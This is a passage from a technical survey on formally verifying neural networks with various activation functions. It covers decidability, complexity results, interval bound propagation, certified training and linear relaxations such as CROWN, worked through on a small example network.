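Ivanov and colleagues proved that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable even without Schanuel's conjecture, under a condition on the numbers in the query. They replace each input with an exponential of it, which turns exponentials of weighted sums into products of powers. In the example network, t1 = exp(−x1) and t2 = exp(−x2) give

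y = 1/(1 + t1·t2) + t2/(t1 + t2).

No exponential remains in the formula, so Tarski's algorithm for ordinary real arithmetic applies. With a second hidden layer, the outputs of the first layer's sigmoids appear in the exponents, and the substitution no longer removes every exponential.

The condition requires e^b to be rational for every bias b, and e^(c/d) to be rational for every bound c of the box, where d is a common denominator of the weights. Ivanov and colleagues call this mild because tiny changes to the network are enough to satisfy it, but a proof about the changed network does not carry over to the original. Since e^b is irrational for every rational b except 0, a network with nonzero rational biases never satisfies the condition. The example network has no biases and still fails, because t1 and t2 range from 1/e to e.

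The condition is unnecessary if the weights, biases and bounds are all rational. For some whole number N, every constant in the new formula is then a rational multiple of a power of e^(1/N). Hermite proved in 1873 that e satisfies no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, and it follows that e^(1/N) doesn't either. Tarski's algorithm reduces the query to the signs of certain polynomials at e^(1/N). Each value is nonzero unless the polynomial itself is zero, so computing it to enough digits always determines its sign. One-hidden-layer sigmoid networks with rational weights and biases are therefore decidable on any box with rational bounds.

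### How hard exact verification is

A hardness result sets a minimum difficulty for a problem, whether or not an algorithm for it exists. *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) compares activation functions by how hard they make reachability, the problem of deciding whether some input in a given region produces an output in a given region. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU. The networks in the paper may also contain neurons that output their weighted sum unchanged.

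Several of the results use the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations with integer coefficients has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ consists of all problems that reduce to this one in polynomial time. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. Researchers widely believe that ∃ℝ is larger than NP.

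Wurm proved that reachability is ∃ℝ-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete, for every nonlinear polynomial activation function. The function f(z) = z² shows why, since

pq = ((p + q)² − p² − q²)/2.

Three squaring neurons can multiply two unknowns, and polynomial equations are built from such products and sums. Problems in ∃ℝ are decidable, so a curved activation function doesn't by itself prevent exact verification.

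With ELU, reachability is ∃ℝ-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in ∃ℝ. Three ELU neurons can multiply. If their pre-activations are a, b and a + b, with a and b at most 0, adding 1 to each output gives e^a, e^b and e^(a + b), and the third is the product of the first two. This multiplies only numbers between 0 and 1, but Wurm shows that the exponential on an interval is enough for hardness. Membership in ∃ℝ is unproved for ELU, because its exponential branch isn't polynomial.

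The abstract of the 2023 paper also claims ∃ℝ-hardness for "various sigmoidal functions", but the theorem covers the arctangent, which is S-shaped, and not sigmoid or tanh. Wurm proves only NP-hardness for those two and lists a better classification of sigmoid as an open question. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems related to ∃ℝ, cites these results as hardness for "many common non-linear activation functions", but they don't establish ∃ℝ-hardness for sigmoid or tanh.

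The multiplication trick for ELU doesn't carry over directly to sigmoid. Adding pre-activations multiplies the ratios h/(1 − h), and a network can't compute these ratios as weighted sums of the outputs h.

NP-hardness needs much less than multiplication. As in the ReLU proof, it is enough to force an input between 0 and 1 to be exactly 0 or 1, and sigmoid does this with the condition

sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(1 − x) = sigmoid(0) + sigmoid(1).

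Both sides are equal at x = 0 and x = 1. Between these points, the left side is larger because sigmoid bends downwards there. At x = 0.5, the left side is about 1.245 and the right side about 1.231. Linear inequalities on the inputs can then represent the clauses of a satisfiability problem. The same condition works for tanh, and Wurm generalises the idea to every nonlinear function that is continuous on some interval.

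Multiplication can also enter a query without a nonlinear activation function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks with no nonlinearity, for which questions about inputs reduce to linear programs. If the weights are uncertain too, even slightly, verification becomes ∃ℝ-complete because unknown weights multiply unknown values. The activation function therefore determines the difficulty of a robustness query only because the weights are fixed.

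### Undecidable, not known to be decidable, and hard

Three different claims about exact verification are easy to confuse:

- Undecidable means that someone has proved that no algorithm can always answer correctly.
- Not known to be decidable means that nobody has found an algorithm or proved that none exists.
- Hard means that the problem is at least as difficult as every problem in some class. Many hard problems are decidable, including verification of ReLU networks.

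| Reachability for | Does an algorithm exist? | Proved difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and LeakyReLU networks | yes | NP-complete |
| Networks with a nonlinear polynomial activation function | yes | ∃ℝ-complete |
| ELU networks | unknown | ∃ℝ-hard |
| Sigmoid and tanh networks | unknown in general | NP-hard |
| A ReLU network applied to its own output any number of times | no | undecidable |

The last row comes from Bournez and colleagues. They construct ReLU networks with four neurons per layer that can simulate any computer program when applied repeatedly to their own output. Deciding whether the output ever enters a given region then means deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. This result depends on unlimited repetition, so it doesn't apply to a feed-forward network that runs once.

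Hankala and colleagues show that the training problem is undecidable if neurons may use the sine function. Sine is zero at regular intervals, so formulas that contain it can define the whole numbers, and no algorithm can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. The exponential, sigmoid, tanh and ELU only rise and have no such repeating pattern, so the result for sine is no evidence that problems about networks that use them are undecidable.

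### What a tolerance changes

If only exact ties prevent a decision, a verifier that doesn't have to resolve them can always finish. δ-decidability is one way to formalize this. The algorithm reports either that the constraints have no solution or that they have one after each is relaxed by δ, a small positive rational number chosen in advance. When only the relaxed constraints have a solution, both answers are true and the algorithm may return either.

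Ivanov and colleagues show that reachability for sigmoid networks of any depth is δ-decidable, by rewriting the network as a system of differential equations with switches. In practice they used the tool Flow* instead of dReach because Flow* scaled better, although it lacks dReach's δ-decidability guarantee.

Allowing a small error also reduces the complexity. Isac and colleagues cite a result by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska that computing the largest and smallest outputs to within an error ε is NP-complete for activation functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which all five functions have. Isac and colleagues then show how to turn any query with linear conditions on the outputs into the question of whether a single output can reach 0. This adds one input, plus a few neurons for each "and" and "not" in the condition.

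This applies the tolerance only to the final output, whereas δ-decidability relaxes every constraint. Isac and colleagues leave the relation between the two for future work. They also describe the tolerant question as whether the output can reach −ε instead of 0. Taken literally, this is still an exact question, and a tie is still possible, now at −ε. A tolerance helps only if either answer is acceptable within some range.

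Bournez and colleagues define such a range explicitly. Their robust verification problem has a region of forbidden outputs, which for a robustness query are the outputs that give the wrong label. The required answers are:

- "Yes" if some allowed input leads to an output within distance δ of the forbidden region.
- "No" if no allowed input leads to an output within distance 2δ of it.

This is a promise problem, so the algorithm must answer correctly only if one of these two cases holds. It may give either answer for any network whose closest output is more than δ but at most 2δ from the forbidden region.

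Robust verification is NP-complete even for networks with at most six neurons per layer. This holds for every activation function that is continuous, isn't a polynomial and has a nonzero slope at some point where it is smooth, provided a computer can quickly approximate its values and a Lipschitz constant on any bounded interval. ReLU, LeakyReLU, ELU, sigmoid and tanh all meet these conditions, so piecewise-linear and exponential functions no longer differ in worst-case complexity when verification is robust.

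The gap helps explain why the problem is in NP, because a rounded counterexample is enough evidence. The Lipschitz constants limit how far rounding can move the output, and an approximate calculation can distinguish a distance of at most δ from one of more than 2δ.

The example network with sigmoid shows what the answers mean. Suppose that outputs of 1.47 or more are forbidden. The largest output is about 1.4621, so the closest output is about 0.0079 away from the forbidden region. Leaving aside the convention in the definition that all values lie between 0 and 1, three choices of δ give three results:

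- With δ = 0.01, the answer must be "yes", although no input violates the property.
- With δ = 0.005, the distance lies between δ and 2δ, so either answer is allowed.
- With δ = 0.003, the distance is more than 2δ, so the answer must be "no".

A "no" proves that the property holds, even if nobody has checked the promise, because an input that violated the property would have an output at distance 0 from the forbidden region, and the algorithm would have to answer "yes". A "yes" shows only that some output comes within 2δ of the region, so it may be a false alarm. A verifier that reports "holds" for "no" and "unknown" for "yes" is therefore sound but incomplete.

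A smaller δ produces fewer false alarms. If a network has any positive margin, repeating the test with smaller and smaller values of δ eventually proves it robust. If the largest output exactly equals the limit, the answer is "yes" every time, and no finite number of tests can distinguish this tie from a positive margin too small for the values of δ tried.

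## What do interval methods need from an activation function?

Interval propagation requires much less of an activation function than exact methods do, but it is less precise. The function only has to be non-decreasing. It can contain exponentials and does not need linear branches.

### From an input box to an output range

The calculation alternates between two steps. For a linear layer, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If the layer has weight matrix A and bias b, and its inputs have centres μ and radii r, then its weighted sums have centres Aμ + b and radii |A|r. Here |A| contains the absolute values of the weights, because changing a weight's sign reverses an interval without changing its width. In the example network, z2 = x1 − x2 has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2.

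If the activation function f is non-decreasing, then l ≤ z ≤ u implies f(l) ≤ f(z) ≤ f(u), so the activation step can compute the new interval, [f(l), f(u)], from the ends of the old one. If f is also continuous, it takes every value between f(l) and f(u), so no tighter interval would contain all its outputs. A complete pass takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

This argument doesn't depend on slopes or linear pieces, so it applies to all five functions. It also applies to ELU with scale 2, which has a corner at zero and is not convex. If a function decreases somewhere, its values at the ends of an interval may not give its range. For example, z² equals 4 at both ends of [−2, 2], but its range there is [0, 4]. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, give a general rule for such cases, which takes the smallest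 and largest values of f on the interval. Finding these values can be an optimisation problem.

### The example network and the dependency problem

Both pre-activations of the example network range over [−2, 2], so interval propagation gives the output y the range [2f(−2), 2f(2)]. For all five functions, the exact range is [2f(−1), 2f(1)]. The last column of the table gives the exact width divided by the interval width. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calls this ratio "tightness", and a value of 1 means the intervals are exact.

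| | Interval range | Exact range | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | 0.50 |
| LeakyReLU | [−0.4, 4] | [−0.2, 2] | 0.50 |
| ELU | [−1.729, 4] | [−1.264, 2] | 0.57 |
| Sigmoid | [0.238, 1.762] | [0.538, 1.462] | 0.61 |
| Tanh | [−1.928, 1.928] | [−1.523, 1.523] | 0.79 |

All of the loss occurs when the output layer adds the two intervals, since [f(−2), f(2)] is the exact range of each neuron. The upper end of the sum, 2f(2), would need z1 = 2 and z2 = 2 at once, but z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Without any activation function, y would be 2x1, with range [−2, 2], but interval propagation would still return [−4, 4].

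This is the dependency problem, the loss of precision from shared inputs seen in the steering example. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) gives it as the reason interval bounds are generally not the tightest. One remedy is to solve an optimisation problem that maximises or minimises each neuron's pre-activation. Another, which needs less computation, is to use linear relaxations, which keep track of the shared inputs.

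The activation function affects how much the loss matters. Between z = 1 and z = 2, ReLU doubles but tanh rises only from 0.76 to 0.96, so wrongly assuming z = 2 adds less error with tanh. This advantage depends on the size of the box. If x1 and x2 range only over [−0.1, 0.1], tanh is almost a straight line on the relevant interval, and its tightness falls to about 0.505. Robustness queries often use small boxes, so the 0.79 in the table overstates tanh's tightness for many of them.

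The signs of the weights matter more. If every weight is non-negative, interval propagation is exact for all five functions, because raising an input never lowers the output. The output is therefore largest when all inputs are at their upper limits and smallest when all are at their lower limits. In the example, the single −1 in z2 = x1 − x2 causes all the loss of precision. With +1 instead, both neurons would compute x1 + x2 and could reach 2 at the same input. Minus signs are harder to avoid in a classifier, because a robustness query subtracts one label's score from another's.

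### When a bounded range helps

The property to prove was y ≤ 2.5. It holds for all five functions, but interval propagation proves it only for sigmoid and tanh, the two bounded ones. This is weak evidence that boundedness helps verification, because a sum of two sigmoid or two tanh values is always below 2, so the property holds for these functions on every input, even outside the box. The advantage disappears with a limit closer to the true maximum. On the box, y stays below 1.47 with sigmoid and below 1.6 with tanh, but the interval bounds of 1.762 and 1.928 are too loose to prove either limit.

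A chain of single neurons shows a different effect. Let h start in [−1, 1], and let each layer replace h with f(10h). After three layers, the ranges are approximately:

| | Range after three layers |
|---|---|
| ReLU | [0, 1000] |
| LeakyReLU | [−1, 1000] |
| ELU | [−1, 1000] |
| Sigmoid | [0.9933, 0.99995] |
| Tanh | [−1, 1], with neither end reached |

All five ranges are correct apart from rounding, so they don't show that intervals are less precise with ReLU than with tanh. Each layer has one neuron with one input, so interval arithmetic loses no dependencies, and an input of 1 really does produce 1000 in the ReLU chain. The growth comes from the function itself and doesn't necessarily prevent a proof, because the differences between scores may grow by the same factor.

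Sigmoid's outputs are always positive, so after the first layer each multiplication by 10 pushes the values towards the flat upper end of the curve. The resulting intervals are very narrow because the chain has lost most of the information about its input.

In wider networks, the dependency problem can compound across layers. Suppose each of ten layers computes the sum and the difference of two values, as the example's first layer does, and large biases keep every ReLU positive. Two such layers double each input, but interval propagation quadruples the widths, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times too wide. With tanh, the excess can't grow indefinitely, because each output stays between −1 and 1. If 100 tanh neurons feed the next neuron through weights of at most 0.1 in absolute value, its pre-activation stays within 10 of its bias, however loose the earlier bounds were.

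Such a cap is useful if an input has no known limits, as with a faulty sensor, or if the property to be proved is itself a limit on a later quantity. It is much less useful for robustness. Suppose the bounds on the last hidden layer are so wide that every tanh neuron has nearly the full interval [−1, 1]. The lower bound on the difference between two labels' scores is then roughly its bias minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights, whatever the reference input. If that number were positive, the first label would beat the second on every possible input. The bound therefore cannot prove robustness between two labels if each outscores the other on some inputs.

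### What intervals can prove in principle

The particular networks in these examples have loose intervals, but a different network for the same task might have tight ones. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues prove in their interval universal approximation theorem that, for any continuous function g on a closed and bounded region and any positive tolerance δ, there is a network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the smallest and largest values of g on that box. Baader and colleagues had earlier proved this for ReLU.

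The theorem applies to every activation function that is "squashable". A function is squashable if it is non-decreasing and approaches two different finite limits on the left and on the right, or if weighted sums and copies of it can build such a function. Sigmoid and tanh satisfy the first condition directly. ReLU and ELU don't, because they grow without limit, but for both of them

t(x) = f(1 − f(−x))

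has the required limits. With ReLU, t is 0 up to x = −1, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0, and then stays there. With ELU, it rises from −1 to 2.

The paper doesn't mention LeakyReLU, and the formula fails for it because LeakyReLU is unbounded on both sides. But two LeakyReLU neurons can compute a ReLU, so LeakyReLU is also squashable. The proof requires a bounded function, and one can be built from any of the five activation functions.

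After shifting and scaling t so that its limits are 0 and 1, the construction goes as follows:

1. Multiply the input of t by a large number, so that t rises from near 0 to near 1 over a very short distance, like a step.
2. Subtract one shifted step from another. The result is near 1 on a chosen interval and near 0 a little way outside it.
3. Add these functions for all coordinates and apply another step to the total. This indicates whether an input lies in a chosen box.
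4. Cut the range of g into slices of height δ/3. For each slice, add up the indicators of all boxes on a fine grid where g lies above the slice, and apply a third step. The sum of these steps, multiplied by δ/3, approximates g.

In the last step, the cap keeps the output between 0 and 1 even if the input box overlaps many grid boxes and the sum of their indicators is very uncertain. Each slice therefore contributes an error of at most δ/3, and nearly all of the error comes from the few slices close to the smallest and largest values of g.

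The theorem also applies to robustness. Suppose an ideal continuous classifier is robust around a set of reference inputs and never touches its decision boundary there. Then there is a network that gives those inputs the same labels and that interval propagation can prove robust around all of them. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a similar theorem for floating-point arithmetic, where even a network with the identity as its activation function can reproduce any rounded target function exactly. Such a network would be linear in real arithmetic, so the nonlinearity must come from rounding.

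The network constructed in the proof is too large to build for any realistic task. Each indicator needs only 2m + 1 sigmoid or tanh neurons for m inputs, or 4m + 2 ReLU neurons, but the network needs too many indicators. For a small image of a handwritten digit, a grid that divides each pixel's range into ten intervals has 10^784 cells.

Converting a given network into one with accurate intervals is computationally hard in general. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues consider networks with inputs and output between 0 and 1, and ask for the ends of the output range to within δ. If δ is at least 1/2, the answer [1/2, 1/2] always suffices. For any smaller δ the problem is NP-hard, whichever squashable function the network uses. An efficient conversion would make this problem efficiently solvable, since a single interval pass through the new network would give the range. Even someone who already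 has a robust network may therefore find it hard to construct a provably robust one.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is consistent with the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees a suitable network for any given function and tolerance, because Mirman and colleagues fix the network first and then choose a specification for which its intervals are too imprecise.

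Their second result is a limit on networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of roughly 1/α points, up to a constant factor, at distance 2 from one another, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at radius α. A robust classifier is still possible, because the boxes around the points don't overlap. This limit doesn't apply to the construction above because it has at least three hidden layers.

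### Training with interval bounds

In practice, researchers get tight intervals by training networks to have them. For each training example, the training program propagates the box around it and computes a lower bound on every score difference. It then adjusts the weights as if the network had produced these worst-case values. This is one form of certified training, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, interval propagation is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call its success perhaps surprising, given how loose the bounds are. It probably succeeds because loose bounds raise the training error, so training favours weights that keep the bounds tight.

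Training needs the slopes of f at l and u as well as its values there, because gradients pass back through both endpoints. At a corner such as ReLU's, software picks one of the two slopes. Flat regions are a more serious problem. The slope of tanh is about 0.07 at z = 2 and about 8 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 10, so almost no gradient passes back once the bounds saturate. ReLU has a similar problem on one side, since it passes no gradient back through a negative lower bound. The usual schedule, which starts with a small ε and gradually increases it, should reduce saturation early in training, but it was developed to stabilise interval training generally.

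Kaulen and colleagues compared four training methods. IBP, the original interval method, gradually shifts from the ordinary training error to the worst-case error. CROWN-IBP adds linear relaxations. SABR propagates a smaller box placed around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval error with the error on an adversarial example. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, followed by certified accuracy, the percentage that are also provably robust. Where the paper lists two versions of a method, the table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy.

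| | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 30.82 / 22.20 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Newer methods are clearly better for small boxes. At ε = 8/255, all four have certified accuracies within one percentage point of one another, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the group chose the training settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose the settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were worse at both radii.

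The paper compares training methods rather than activation functions, and it describes interval propagation for ReLU networks, so it offers no evidence on whether tanh's cap or its flat ends matter more in training.

The certified accuracies also reflect more than interval analysis, because Kaulen and colleagues trained with intervals but verified the final networks with αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per query. The choice of verifier matters most for small boxes. For the original MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 51.35% with an incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. At ε = 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

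## How are linear bounds fitted to each function?

Linear relaxations keep track of the shared inputs that interval propagation ignores. No single linear formula gives the output of an unstable ReLU, or of a sigmoid over any range, so a relaxation uses two. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies in the range [l, u], the relaxation consists of a lower line az + b and an upper line cz + d with

az + b ≤ f(z) ≤ cz + d for every z from l to u.

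The lines may cross f outside [l, u], because the neuron's input never falls there. All five functions have bounding lines over every bounded range, so the method doesn't require linear branches or an answer to Tarski's problem. The functions differ in how closely two lines can follow them.

### Carrying the lines back to the inputs

Bound propagation uses these lines to turn the whole network into one linear formula in the inputs. To bound an output from above, a verifier works backwards:

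1. Write the output, or the difference between two scores, as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each neuron's output with its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. Each replacement can only raise the total.
3. Replace each pre-activation with its own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms. This step is exact.
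4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. Then set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

For a lower bound, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 2 and the two limits in step 4. Terms that share an input can cancel in step 3.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, proved that the procedure, which they named CROWN, gives valid bounds for any activation function that can be bounded by one line above and one below. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, handled only ReLU and required the two lines to be parallel. By choosing the slopes separately for each neuron, CROWN certified robustness at distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did. It took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. According to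 LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, another well-known method, DeepPoly, does the same analysis.

Step 2 needs a range [l, u] for every neuron. A verifier gets these ranges by running the same procedure on the earlier layers, treating each pre-activation as an output. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that the run time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. A faster variant takes the hidden layers' ranges from interval propagation, but these ranges are wider, which forces the lines further from the function. As a compromise, LeCates and Wu's tool Luna computes intervals first and then tightens only the ranges of neurons that are still unstable.

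Limiting each neuron to two lines makes steps 1 to 4 possible, though a linear program could use more. Kern and colleagues note that with exactly two lines, substitution gives the same bound as a linear program under mild conditions, and does so much faster.

### ReLU, LeakyReLU and ELU

A stable ReLU or LeakyReLU neuron is linear on its range and needs no relaxation. For an unstable ReLU neuron, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the standard lines. The upper line is the chord, which joins the function's values at the two ends of the range:

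f(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

For LeakyReLU with slope 0.1 on negative inputs, the upper line is the chord through (l, 0.1l) and (u, u), and the lower line can have any slope from 0.1 to 1. The gap between the chord and the function is largest at z = 0, where it is −lu/(u − l) for ReLU and 0.9 times that for LeakyReLU, so a small slope on negative inputs makes the relaxation slightly tighter.

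For ELU with scale 1, the upper bound is also a chord, and any tangent can serve as the lower bound. The tangent at a negative point t has slope e^t, and the tangent at a positive point is the line z. Unlike ReLU, ELU still needs two lines when its input range is entirely negative, because its exponential branch is curved.

These rules work because all three functions are convex, and a convex function lies below its chords and above its tangents. The chord across the input range is also the tightest upper line at every point in that range, since any valid upper line must be at least as high at both ends. A verifier therefore only has to choose the lower line.

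ELU loses this simplicity at other scales. At scale 2, the chord from z = −0.1 to z = 1 has the value −0.08 at z = 0, which is below the function's value of 0. A verifier that used this chord as an upper bound could therefore "prove" something false.

The width of the range also matters. On [−0.1, 0.1], ReLU's chord is 0.05 above the function at zero, while ELU's chord is never more than 0.003 above ELU, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short range and ReLU still has a corner. However, when the box is small, many ReLU neurons need no bounding lines, whereas every sigmoid or tanh neuron with an uncertain input needs them.

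### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are convex for negative z and concave for positive z. A concave function lies above its chords and below its tangents, and the reverse is true of a convex function, so whether a chord or a tangent can serve as the upper or lower bound depends on the signs of l and u.

| Function | Range | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | l < 0 < u | chord | through the origin, slope 0 to 1 |
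| LeakyReLU (slope 0.1) | l < 0 < u | chord | through the origin, slope 0.1 to 1 |
| ELU (scale 1) | l < 0 | chord | any tangent |
| Sigmoid, tanh | u ≤ 0 | chord | any tangent |
| Sigmoid, tanh | l ≥ 0 | any tangent | chord |
| Sigmoid, tanh | l < 0 < u | tangent at a positive point, or chord | tangent at a negative point, or chord |

The bound in the last row needs checking, because a tangent at a positive point may pass below the curve near l. Henriksen and Lomuscio show in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* that if the tangent is not below the curve at l, it is not below it anywhere on the range, so checking l is enough. CROWN picks the tangent that passes through the curve's point at l.

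If that tangent would touch the curve beyond u, the chord is the upper line instead. For example, over [−3, 0.5], sigmoid's chord has slope 0.164, while the curve's slope at 0.5 is 0.235. The curve therefore approaches its right end from below the chord, so the chord is a valid upper bound. Lower lines follow by symmetry.

### Upper bounds for the example network

Both pre-activations of the example network range over [−2, 2], and the output is y = f(z1) + f(z2). Both weights are positive, so the upper bound uses two upper lines. With the ReLU chord 0.5z + 1, they give

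y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x2 cancels. The other functions follow the same pattern, with a tangent at z = 1 for sigmoid and tanh.

| | Upper line | Bound on y | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5z + 1 | 3 | 2 |
| LeakyReLU | 0.55z + 0.9 | 2.9 | 2 |
| ELU | 0.716z + 0.568 | 2.568 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.197z + 0.534 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| Tanh | 0.420z + 0.342 | 1.523 | 1.523 |

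The linear bounds are all tighter than the interval bounds, which were 4 for ReLU, LeakyReLU and ELU. They are still too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5 for those three functions, although ELU comes close. For sigmoid and tanh, the linear bounds prove the stricter limits of 1.47 and 1.6, which the interval bounds could not.

In each row, the bound is twice the height of the line at z = 1, because z1 + z2 = 2x1 is at most 2. The best line is therefore the one that is lowest at z = 1. A tangent at z = 1 touches the function there, so its bound is exact. For the convex functions, no upper line is lower than the chord, which is 0.5 above ReLU at z = 1.

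So a function can be easy to bound tightly even though its exact decision problem is unsettled. In this example, bounding each neuron with two lines gives an exact upper bound on the output for sigmoid, but one that is 50% too high for ReLU. However, the example favours the S-shaped functions. The network's output is largest where both pre-activations equal 1, on the concave side of the curve, so the same tangent suits both neurons.

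The mixed-integer encoding with fractional binary variables gave the same value of 3 for ReLU, because it also fits its constraints to one neuron at a time. Bounds loosen in a similar way when the allowed inputs form a ball instead of a box. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that for two ReLU neurons that each take one input, bound propagation finds the best linear bound on a square but is too loose by a factor of √2 on the disc inside it. With n inputs, the factor can be as large as √n.

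### Why the line of least area can be the wrong one

Sigmoid and tanh have infinitely many valid tangents, and a verifier needs a rule for choosing one. A natural rule is to minimise the area between the line and the curve. Henriksen and Lomuscio worked out the answer for upper lines and built it into their verifier, VeriNet:

- If the chord is valid, use it.
- Otherwise, use the tangent at the midpoint of the range, if that is valid.
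- Otherwise, use the valid tangent that touches the curve at the smallest z. This tangent passes through the curve's point at l.

The midpoint appears because the area under a straight line equals the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, so the area is smallest when the line is as low as possible there. The tangent in the third case has no closed formula, so VeriNet approximates it step by step from u downwards. Every step gives a valid line, so the approximation can stop at any time.

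Over [−2, 2], sigmoid falls under the third case. The upper line of least area is 0.204z + 0.527, which touches the curve at about z = 0.917. The tangent at 0 cannot serve as an upper bound because it equals 0 at z = −2, where the curve is at 0.119. The least-area line gives the example network an upper bound of 1.463, which is almost exact.

The same line does badly in another network with the same hidden layer. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) use two sigmoid neurons with pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 on the same box. (The first author is not the Zhang of the CROWN paper.) To prove robustness, they must show that 7h2 − h1 is positive, where h1 and h2 are the neurons' outputs. They compare the lines of least area with the simpler choice of tangents at the two ends of the range. The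 middle column shows the results of using the same lines in the example network.

| Lines for sigmoid on [−2, 2] | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Lower bound on 7h2 − h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least area | 1.463 | −0.079 |
| Tangents at the ends | 1.552 | 0.177 |
| Best lines for this output | 1.462 | 0.307 |
| Exact value | 1.462 | 0.334 |

The end tangents can prove the property but the lines of least area can't, even though the end tangents enclose a much larger area. The paper rounds the slopes, but the proof also works without rounding, when the end tangents give 0.164. For the sum h1 + h2, the lines of least area do better than the end tangents.

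Which rule gives the tighter bound depends on where the output reaches its extreme. The difference 7h2 − h1 is smallest at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, where z1 = 0 and z2 = −2. Any error in the lower line of h2 at z2 = −2 is multiplied by seven. The end tangent touches the curve at that point, but the line of least area is 0.055 below the curve. The best combination uses the end tangent below h2 and the line of least area above h1.

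Sigmoid also loses its advantage over ReLU here. With ReLU in both neurons, the smallest value of 7h2 − h1 is −2, and bound propagation finds this value exactly by using the chord as the upper bound on h1 and the line 0 as the lower bound on h2. With sigmoid, even the best lines leave a gap of 0.027 between the computed bound and the true minimum.

Zhang and Wu's group found the same inconsistency on larger networks. They measured the average distance at which each of three tools could prove robustness on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet did best on 13 networks and DeepCert, which uses parallel lines in some cases, did best on the other seven. Most differences between the two were tiny, such as 0.0077 against 0.0076.

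Zhang and colleagues responded with two methods. For networks with one hidden layer, they use a gradient search to find the best lines for the output, as in the third row of the table. With more layers, the search problem is no longer convex, so they use lines that match the function's value at the end of the range, like the end tangents above. They prove that these lines give the tightest output ranges possible with linear relaxations if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights have the same sign.

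The theorem is correct but less useful than it sounds, because reversing the sign of some inputs turns such a network into one with only non-negative weights, for which plain interval propagation is already exact. The paper's example shows this. After changing the negative weights to positive ones, the paper reports an output range of [1.430, 10.570], which is 12 times sigmoid's interval [0.119, 0.881], up to rounding. For networks with mixed signs, the evidence for these lines is experimental. They increased the proved distance by up to 122% on convolutional networks.

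### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

No rule for a single neuron is best for every output, so a verifier can adjust the lines to the output it is bounding. α-CROWN does this for ReLU by optimizing the slope α of the lower line for each unstable neuron. It starts from CROWN's slopes and uses gradient descent to tighten the output bound, keeping each slope between 0 and 1. The problem isn't convex, so the search may miss the best slopes. But every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bound is sound whenever the search stops.

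The lower bound of the example network shows why this helps. With ReLU and lower lines of slope α, y ≥ α(z1 + z2) = 2αx1, which is at least −2α. Slope 0 gives the exact minimum of 0, and slope 1 gives −2. The area rule doesn't determine which slope to use, because on [−2, 2] every slope from 0 to 1 leaves the same area between the line and the function.

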